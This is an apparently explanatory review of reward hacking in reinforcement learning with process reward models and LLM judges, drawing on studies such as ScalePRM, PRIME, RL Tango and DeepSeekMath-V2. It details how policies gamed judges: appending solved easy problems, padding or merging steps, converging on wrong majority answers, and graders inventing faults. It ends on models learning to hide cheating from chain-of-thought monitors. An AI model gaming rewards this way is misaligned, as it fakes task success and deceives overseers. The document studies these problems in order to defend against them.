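Without format rules, the policy learned to append easy problems to its answers. In one example, the task was to find how long a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204 minutes, but the policy answered 2.5. It then wrote out an unrelated exercise (multiplying a two-number matrix by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$), solved it correctly, and repeated it. The judge gave the response a reward of 1.0.

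Both versions that judged individual steps, with and without written reasons, were giving the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. The version that gave only a final verdict was not exploited until about training step 400, when it failed suddenly. Accuracy on the tests dropped to nearly zero. Explaining each step did not delay this exploit, and step-by-step checking may even have made it easier to find. Because the appended exercise is sound, the judge's last few step verdicts are positive just before it judges the whole response. Xu and colleagues' finding that reward models make little use of the question is consistent with this explanation, although they did not test generative PRMs.

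The remedy was a set of format rules that make the reward zero unless the response contains exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A simple program can enforce these rules, so the protection does not depend on the judge's understanding. The rules would not stop a policy from solving an easier problem from the start and putting that answer in the only answer tag, though Rahman and colleagues do not report that any policy did this.

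### Splitting the work and merging it

The step-augmented reward led the policy to write more steps. Averaging step scores generally lets a policy dilute a mistake by adding trivial steps. If a failed solution has one bad step in four, three quarters of its steps pass and it earns $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. If the policy adds trivial steps until the same mistake is one step in twenty, the solution earns $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$.

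The difference of 0.08 is small next to the 0.6 for a "yes" verdict, but it can have a large effect because GRPO measures rewards relative to their spread within a group. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem fail, and 15 of them receive 0.30 while the padded one receives 0.38. The padded solution's advantage is 3.87, the same as the only correct solution among 16 would receive under an answer check. Padding can therefore dominate the update on problems that the policy cannot solve.

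In a published example, the policy had to find the sum of the number bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Its solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270. In the longer solution, "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used" is a separate step. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, and would earn the full reward if the judge accepted every step. Extra steps can raise the reward on this problem only if the judge rejects a step, so the policy had probably learned a general habit of adding them from problems where they did raise the reward.

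The number of steps grew even faster with selective advantage, although its formula contains no average. Rahman and colleagues observed that the judge finds few errors in very long solutions. Under selective advantage, a failed solution loses reward only on the steps the judge marks incorrect. If the judge marks one step out of 40, the other 39 lose no reward, so the policy can reduce the penalty for failing by writing longer solutions.

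The global step reward had the opposite effect, and policies put the whole solution inside one step tag. Take two entirely correct solutions, one in four steps and one in a single step. Their step rewards are 0.25 four times and 1 once, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After normalisation, each of the four steps is worth −0.5 and the single step is worth 2.0. Both solutions pass, so the verdict part of the advantage is zero and the step part decides:

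| | Sum of normalised rewards from the first step | Contribution to the advantage (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in four steps | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Correct solution in one step | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The judge still tried to divide the single block into several parts, but it usually marked the first part as correct, and the program counted one correct step out of one.

Rahman and colleagues say both failures happen without step penalties, which implies that the penalties prevented them. But they don't define these penalties or give a formula or size for them, so others can't check how much tuning the penalties need. Across three tests, selective advantage averaged 44.0% accuracy, the global and process-aware rewards both averaged about 41%, and the step-augmented reward did worst. Using the step verdicts directly gained at most 3 points over using the final verdict alone, and each way of using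 them created a new exploit.

### Did the judge beat an answer key?

The main result in *ScalePRM* is that the policy trained with the judge that gives reasons, using the process-aware reward, averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on answer checks. The lead on each of the two 30-problem AIME tests is one problem. The largest lead is 7.2 points on AMC23, but some scores listed for that test are consistent with 40 questions and others with 83, so the policies may not all have taken the same version of the test.

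The scores plotted during training also differ from those in the main results. The next table shows three sets of averages, each over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the individual test scores.

| Reward from | During training | Main results, one greedy answer | Average of 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with reasons | 41.1 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| PRM without reasons | 34.0 | 42.1 | 37.5 |
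| Answer checks | 38.0 | 42.4 | 40.3 |

The scores differ by several points between columns, but the order is the same in every column. The averages of 16 answers are the least noisy, and by that measure the lead over answer checks is 4.0 points on one AIME test and 6.9 on the other. The lead therefore probably doesn't come from one lucky answer per test, but the researchers report no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

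Written reasons helped in training even though they had lowered the score on ProcessBench, which is another case where a fixed test ranked judges differently from their usefulness as rewards. The comparison with answer checks is less direct than it looks, because the PRM learned from a 32-billion-parameter model and passes some of that model's knowledge to a 7-billion-parameter policy, which an answer key cannot do.

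Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no judge. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and solutions that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward. Accuracy at first kept pace with training that checked answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting is useful for labelling a fixed set of solutions, but a policy can exploit it when the votes come from the solutions it writes during training.

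### Correct answers that come from nowhere

A judge might do better than an answer key because it can reject a correct answer that the policy reached by unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct final answers. In one, the model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, it suddenly writes down the correct pair, checks it for $n = 1$ and declares it the only solution. The researchers use the term "miracle step" for a jump to a correct result without a valid derivation.

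Mang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes recalls the answer. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems where correct answers came with other kinds of flaw. This fits memorisation from pretraining, but they note that the link is only a correlation.

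Their remedy is a judge that follows a separate rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, with criteria such as checking the conditions of a theorem and linking each step to the one before. It then used them to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an analysis and then predict these scores. This rubric reward model gives the whole solution one score, so it is an LLM judge with a detailed prompt and not strictly a PRM.

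The rubric-based judge was better than both alternatives tested at spotting correct answers with unsound reasoning. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a prompted model that had the list of flaws but no rubric, and 0.38 for a discriminative PRM. But 17.6% of the solutions that received the full 10 points were still unsound, and a policy trained on this reward could learn to favour unsound solutions like these.

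The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with PPO, once on answer checks and once on the rubric scores. They counted the flaws in each policy's solutions that reached the correct answer:

| Flaw | Trained on answer checks | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions left unchecked | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

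Miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that do not affect the answer became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. They argue that the policy was not rewarded for length, because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But testing this requires the correlation between length and the rubric score. If the judge gave longer solutions higher scores even though they were less often sound, that would itself be a sign of hacking.

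On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution among 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and its mistakes accumulate over so many attempts. Gemini also wrote the rubrics and supplied the training scores, so a policy could score well by matching its preferences. However, its judgments agreed well with human ones (an F1 of 0.90) and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. This makes the drop in miracle steps credible, even if the 62.6% is too high.

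### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

A judge's explanation is useful evidence only if the verdict depends on it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this for judges that choose the better of two responses to a general request. A judge that guesses will be right half the time, even if its explanation is wrong. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually correct. The human reviewer had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

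Judges often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Reinforcement learning that rewards a judge only for correct choices also reinforces the flawed critiques that accompany them. After such training, one judge's critiques relied on generic words such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

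Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that agree with human ones. Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and compares them. The researchers considered measuring agreement by recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the judge also makes. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, one version of recall was the most accurate measure they tried, at 94%. They did not use it because it tended to cause reward hacking when the judge trained on it.

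A judge rewarded for recall could exploit the reward by listing many complaints. If the human reviewer makes two points and the judge lists ten complaints that include both, recall is perfect even if the other eight are wrong or trivial. The researchers instead used F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's points that match the reviewer's. The ten complaints then score 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. A judge in training is itself a policy, so it can exploit the scorer of its explanations just as a mathematics policy can exploit a PRM.

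A 7-billion-parameter judge improved from 61.6% to 63.4% on average over seven tests with the F1 bonus, which it could earn only if its choice was also right. (The published average for the improved judge is 64.8%, but the individual scores average 63.4%.) The better explanations also made the judge a better reward. After 100 steps of training, the policy trained on the improved judge won 52% of comparisons on difficult requests against the policy trained on the other judge, and lost 39%. It also wrote shorter responses, so the gain did not come from longer ones.

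### A second model that checks the reported faults

The same problem arises in grading mathematical proofs, where it is easier to verify. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and give it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first, if the grader followed the required format, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert score. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct score, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

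The team then trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the grader's reports. It reads the problem, the proof and the report, and determines whether each reported fault is real and whether the faults justify the score. It returns 0 if all of them are invented and 0.5 if only some are. The grader's new reward multiplies three parts:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

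Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of one minor gap. The table shows what different reports would earn if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Grader's report | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, names the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, names the gap and an invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, names only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
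| Score 1, reports no faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a report of "no faults" even if the proof contains obvious errors, because its task is to check reported faults, not to find new ones. Only the expert score penalises a missed error. A grader that suspects a minor gap but can't find it now gets a higher reward for calling the proof perfect than for making up a fault. Meta-verification reduces the number of made-up faults but may encourage the grader to approve flawed proofs, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

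The team repeats the check to catch errors that a single check misses. For the hardest problems, the final system checks each candidate proof 64 times and looks for a proof that passes every check. If a single check finds a certain fault only 10% of the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent checks would find it. As with the 16 checks in *ScalePRM*, the real figure is lower if the checks tend to miss the same faults.

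Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so the grader learned to write reports that it rates highly, but the reports may not have improved by as much as the ratings did. Such ratings can be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge critiques directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 73% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 27%. The meta-verifier is probably more reliable than those models, because Shao and colleagues trained it on expert ratings and faults in a proof are easier to confirm than faults in an essay.

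The policy that writes the proofs must also assess them. The grader's score for the proof makes up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes its faults and nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect. The team added this part because the policy tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors in them.

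Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring of these proofs, an outside check that most results from training on a judge lack. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 out of 120. Every problem it solved fully had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the policy usually identified the real faults in its own work. A policy can therefore learn a great deal from a judge that explains its verdicts, at least when the model is much larger than those in most PRM experiments and experts help train the judge. Shao and colleagues do not report a policy trained without the meta-verifier, so how much it contributed is unknown.

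## What reduces the exploitation, and what does each remedy leave open?

The simplest remedy is to train on checked answers without PRMs, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) gives three reasons why PRMs are hard to use in reinforcement learning, and reports that DeepSeek's team reached similar conclusions. First, reasoning does not come divided into steps, and it is often unclear whether a step is correct, since a wrong attempt can help by ruling out an approach. Second, a PRM needs updates as the policy changes, but step labels cost too much to collect during training, and estimating them from sampled continuations takes about ten times as many solutions. Third, a separate reward model needs its own data and its own training run.

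Leaving PRMs out means giving up step feedback, and many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no answer that a program could compare.

A program that checks the output may cover only part of the goal. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) trains a policy to repair code that does not compile. The build system shows whether the new code compiles but not whether it fixes the original error, so a policy could earn the reward by deleting the faulty lines. The paper therefore gives 0 to code that fails to compile, 0.5 to code that compiles but differs in meaning from a known repair, and 1 to code that passes both tests. Deleting the faulty lines now earns at most 0.5, but the second test brings back a judge that can make mistakes.

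### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of text the PRM learned from. PRIME, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, retrains the PRM on every batch of solutions and needs only the answer checks to do so. It calculates a score for each token from two language models:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

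Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model that serves as the PRM, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem has reached "42 ÷ 6 =". The reference model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.2 to "8", while the PRM assigns them 0.9 and 0.05. The reward is then $\beta \log 1.5 = 0.41\beta$ for writing "7" and $\beta \log 0.25 = -1.39\beta$ for writing "8".

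The token scores add up to one score for the whole solution. Training raises this total for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others, so nobody has to label the steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this implicit PRM, found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

One round of PRIME works as follows.

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
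2. The program filters the problems by how often the policy solved them.
3. The PRM scores every token in the remaining solutions.
4. The trainer updates the PRM on the same solutions, with the answer checks as labels.
5. The algorithm computes one return from the answer checks and another from the token scores, adds them and updates the policy.

If the policy starts writing "Thank you." instead of a solution, the answer check marks the response wrong and the next PRM update lowers the scores of those words, whereas a fixed PRM would keep rewarding them.

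Cui and colleagues tested whether updating the PRM during the policy's training helps. They trained one PRM in advance on 500,000 additional solutions and measured how well it told correct solutions from wrong ones as the policy trained. When they kept it fixed, it started out accurate and gradually got worse. When they updated it, it got better. A PRM that began as a plain copy of the policy's starting model did better still, even though its initial score for every token was zero. The researchers suspect that starting the policy and the PRM from the same model helped.

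The next table shows accuracy after 240 steps, averaged from the individual scores on seven mathematics and coding tests. The RLOO algorithm compares each solution with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Answer checks only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper gives the RLOO average without PRIME as 36.9, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, PRIME's gain with RLOO is 2.9 points, not 4.1. Much of the gain with GRPO comes from solving two more problems on AIME 2024, and without that test the gain falls to 0.9 points.

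PRIME also needed only 40% as many steps as RLOO to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28% longer according to the published timings (24% according to the text), so PRIME still reached that reward in about half the time. As with PURE, the speedup looks more dependable than the gain in final accuracy.

PRIME needs a known answer for every training problem, so it does not help where answers can't be checked. Its PRM also learns only which steps tend to accompany correct answers. If the policy often reaches the right answer through a miracle step (a jump to the answer without a valid derivation), the PRM can learn to reward that step.

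### Training a judge alongside the policy

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generative PRM, called the verifier, alongside the policy, with one verifier update for every three policy updates. The verifier reads a solution and writes a verdict on each step, then a final verdict. It earns 1 point if the final verdict matches the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for following the format. It is trained without labels for individual steps, so its step verdicts improve only as far as careful checking helps it get the final verdict right.

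This nearly failed early in training because the verifier settled into always replying "incorrect", which is right 90% of the time if 90% of the policy's solutions are wrong. Giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer, correct or wrong, fixed the problem.

The policy's advantage combines the answer check with the step verdicts:

$$\hat{A} = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{A}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{step}}$$

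With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, which the paper describes as a precaution against reward hacking. After 200 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for one trained on answer checks alone. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench, so the gain does not depend on the small competition tests.

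A smaller experiment compared fixed and updated verifiers on joining the last letters of a list of words, a task where a program can check every step. With a fixed verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. When the policy and verifier learned together, the policy did best and the verifier's step verdicts became more accurate. The fixed verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows that a bad fixed verifier does harm but leaves open whether a good one would also have failed.

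The full-scale verifier was still far from reliable, with an average F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench. The paper calls this the best result for a model of that size, but its comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on step labels and scores 73.5.

*RL Tango* gives each of a solution's $K$ steps a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, the same step reward that led policies in *ScalePRM* to put the whole solution into one step. In the earlier example with a one-step and a four-step solution, this reward shifted the advantages by 0.4 in either direction at a fixed weight of 20%. With the weights in *RL Tango*, the shift would be 0.2 at the start of training and 0.002 at the end. Towards the end, the policy learns almost entirely from answer checks, so the small and shrinking weight may protect it more than the verifier's training does.

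The paper gives another reason to expect less hacking. The verifier samples its verdicts, so the same solution can get different ones. This probably doesn't help much, because training optimizes the average reward, and an empty step that the verifier accepts 90% of the time still has a high average reward. Random verdicts make an exploit slower to learn but don't correct the verifier's error.

### Paying for reasoning only when the result is right

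PRIME and *RL Tango* add step rewards to every solution, including wrong ones. *ReCode* (2025) pays for the reasoning behind a program only if the program works. Its reasoning reward is

$$\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{proc}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the code is functionally correct and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a learned score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. A greeting, an empty plan or a fluent but wrong solution earns nothing, however much the reward model likes it. The policy can't trade correctness for a better reasoning score.

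The condition also prevents the policy from learning from partial progress when every solution in a group fails, and the ability to do so is one of the main reasons to use step scores.

When every solution in a group passes, the learned score alone decides which ones GRPO reinforces. The paper counts this as an advantage, because the policy would learn nothing from such a group if only the answers were checked. But GRPO can magnify a trivial difference, as it did with padded solutions. Suppose four correct solutions receive reasoning scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. Their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, exactly as if one had been right and three wrong. If the first solution scored higher only because it used a phrase that the reward model scores highly, the policy would learn to use the phrase. This danger is greatest on easy problems, unlike the exploitation of outcome judges,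 which happened mainly on hard ones.

*Signal Reshaping* compares attempts using only the layered reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. Step scores apply only to attempts that compile, and they redistribute the update among an attempt's steps without changing its total strength. An attempt therefore cannot overtake a better one by collecting step scores. Within a successful attempt, however, a useless step that the judge overrates still receives more reinforcement, which leaves less for the steps that contributed to the success.

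For programs, a trainer can sometimes find the faulty step without a learned scorer. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a failed program and a reference solution side by side and record what each computes. They find the first point where the two diverge in meaning and apply the advantage only to the part of the code responsible, so the code after that point gets no update. Adding fluent comments or extra checking steps can't move the point of divergence.

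This raised accuracy by 3.1 points, or about five problems, to 82.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and by 1.5 points to 68.9% on a second benchmark. Training took 18% longer. The method needs a reference solution for every task. It makes sense only when the failed program takes an approach similar to the reference solution, so the researchers apply it only to programs that meet constraints on the algorithm. It also can't be used on most written reasoning, which can't be run like a program.

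### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Another approach, which Setlur and colleagues argued for in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), is to reward a policy for the progress each step makes instead of for the step's correctness. A step that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.3. A remark that leaves the chance at 0.5 gets nothing, although a PRM that scores correctness might give it 0.95.

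Conditional reward modelling, the method of Zhang and colleagues that did well in beam search, builds on a similar idea. Its model estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ makes the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that the solution is still on track after step $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is the change in its logarithm:

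$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

This reward is never positive, so padding cannot raise the total. The rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, where $T$ is the last step, so the total depends on the model's estimate of the final outcome. The table shows invented values for four responses to the pencil problem.

| Response | $h$ for each step | $S(T)$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
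| Correct, four steps | 0.05 on each | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Correct, with ten remarks added | As above, then 0.01 on each remark | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| Wrong division in step three | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.08 | −2.51 |
| One opening sentence, no solution | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Adding remarks now lowers the reward, and a single error sharply reduces the total. But a response containing only the opening sentence still gets the highest reward if the reward model detects no error in it. The training objective lowers $S(T)$ for every response whose final answer is wrong, so it could prevent this, but only if the training data include responses that stop before giving an answer.

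The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with this reward, with and without answer checks. The next table shows their average results over all six tests and over the three larger ones (MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench).

| Reward | Six tests | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| PURE, PRM only | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 52.4 |
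| Answer checks only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| PRIME, with answer checks | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| PURE, with answer checks | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| Conditional reward model, with answer checks | 49.7 | 55.2 |

Without known answers, the conditional reward model was the only PRM in the comparison to match or slightly beat training on answer checks. Part of its lead on six tests comes from AIME 2024, where it scored 43.3% (13 of 30 problems). Adding answer checks lowered that score to 33.3%, which suggests that chance played a part. On the larger tests, it leads answer checks by 1.5 points. With answer checks added, it is only 0.6 points ahead of PURE, so the choice of PRM seems to matter most when there is no answer key.

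Zhang and colleagues justify the reward with a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that adding the change in some quantity to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best. The best policy under the original reward therefore stays best, but without answer checks there is no original reward. The step rewards then add up to $\log S(T)$, a learned estimate that can be wrong. With answer checks, the final value of $\log S(T)$ is still part of the total and can favour one correct solution over another. The policy trained on this reward remained stable throughout the run, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

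The model also treats fatal errors as irreparable. Policies sometimes correct their own mistakes, but under this reward scheme a correction can never recover the lost reward.

### Training the scorer on solutions that fool it

Adversarial training means finding solutions that the scorer overrates and adding them to the scorer's training data with the correct labels. Juneja and colleagues (2025) applied it to PRMs. The repaired Qwen PRM and the hardened judge described earlier suggest that it makes exploits rarer but does not eliminate them.

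The repair covers the kinds of failure that the search produced and similar ones. A policy that trains for longer or writes in a different style may still find failures that the search missed. Repeating the search during training would help, but someone has to label the new solutions, and using a model to label them adds its own errors.

Adversarial training can also make a scorer too strict. If the scorer learns to reject every solution that opens with "Let's solve this problem step by step", it will reject many good ones, and the policy will learn to avoid a harmless phrase. Developers therefore need to test the retrained scorer on correct solutions that share the features of the exploits.

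### Correcting the scorer from the inside

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) correct the PRM's scores without changing its parameters. They assume that some features of style make a step more likely to get a good label whether or not it is correct, so the PRM learns to reward the style. In one of their examples, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step claiming that $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies.

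Their method has three parts.

1. They train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activations, using about 190,000 steps of reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, which makes the features easier to interpret.
2. They label steps that are wrong but score highly as hacked and all other steps as normal. They then select the features whose average strength differs clearly between the two groups.
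3. For each step, they set the selected features to a range of values, have the PRM score the step at each value, and average the scores.

The average weights each value $z$ by how common it is in the data:

$$\hat{R}(x) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, P(Z = z)$$

Here $Y$ is the PRM's score, $X$ is the reasoning and $Z$ is the strength of the features. Suppose a suspicious feature is present in 20% of steps, and a step would score 0.97 with it and 0.60 without it. The corrected score is $0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.67$ whether or not the step contains the feature, so adding the feature no longer raises the score.

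Song and colleagues used the corrected scores to guide a beam search that kept four candidates. Averaged over three policies and two PRMs, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, with gains in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the selection found features that affect them.

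The correction is small, however, and lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average. A step scored at 0.973 would end up at about 0.93, still high enough to earn a large reward. A change that small can affect which of two closely scored candidates a search selects, but it would do little to stop a policy from learning to produce hacked steps during training.

Some of the selected features may not be stylistic either. The normal group contains correct steps as well as wrong steps with low scores, while every hacked step is wrong. A feature that differs between the groups could therefore partly reflect whether a step is wrong. Song and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. Since their list of features is fixed, a policy could learn to exploit a feature that is not on it.

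### How a team can notice exploitation

None of these methods guarantees that a policy won't find a new exploit, so a team has to watch for one. Tracking the reward alone isn't enough, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tracked the reward together with response length, repetition and accuracy. With a standard PRM, the reward climbed quickly while the responses became long and almost entirely repetitive, and accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed. With the conditional reward model, the four measures showed no such pattern.

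The most direct test for hacking is to track accuracy on problems with known answers that the trainer never uses for rewards. This test exposed the hacking in PURE's runs. The set has to be large enough to show small declines. At 50% accuracy, a score on 200 problems has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a real decline of 3 points can go unnoticed. With 2,000 problems, the standard error is 1.1 points. If the team also uses these problems to choose the best checkpoint, it needs another set for the final result.

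Tasks with known answers may be easier or more clear-cut than the ones the team cares about. A policy could stay accurate on mathematics with checkable answers while learning to pad proofs or essays. An answer check also can't detect unsound reasoning behind a correct result.

A second judge can help detect exploitation on tasks without known answers, as long as it plays no part in the reward. A growing gap between its scores and the training scores is a warning sign of exploitation. But agreement is only weak evidence against exploitation, because scorers can share weaknesses, as Choudhury's extra PRMs probably did. The second judge should therefore differ in its training data, its prompt and, if possible, the kind of evidence it uses.

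Simple counts are cheap enough to run on every response.

| Measure | Exploit it would show | Exploit it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Trivial steps added to collect rewards, or a whole solution merged into one step | A wrong solution with the usual number of steps |
| Response length | Empty answers under 30 tokens, or padding that grows during training | Elaborate nonsense of ordinary length |
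| Repetition | Sentences repeated word for word | Repetition with near-synonyms |
| Phrases such as "let's check" | Checks that appear far more often than before | Whether the policy actually checks anything |

These measures need a baseline, since good training changes them too. Solutions to hard problems often get longer as a policy improves. In the runs with the conditional reward model, phrases such as "rethink" became more common as accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, but the phrases could also be padding, and counting them doesn't show which. If a team adds any of these measures to the reward, the policy can learn to get around it, as PURE's policy did with the penalty for repetition.

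People who read the solutions can recognise exploits that nobody thought to measure, but a random sample finds only common ones. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, reading 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If one in 10,000 does, the same chance requires reading about 30,000. Reviewers can find rare exploits sooner by starting with the responses most likely to contain one, such as those that score highly but have a wrong answer, those on which two judges disagree, and those whose score has risen most since the last checkpoint. However, they can then no longer estimate how common the exploits are. Human reviewers also miss subtle errors in hard mathematics.

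### Judges that read private reasoning

Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer that users see, and developers can read it for signs that a model is cheating. If a judge also scores this text during training, the model can learn to hide those signs without changing its behaviour. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the model's direct incentive to make its reasoning look good to a grader, but it also means the trainer cannot score the individual steps of that reasoning.
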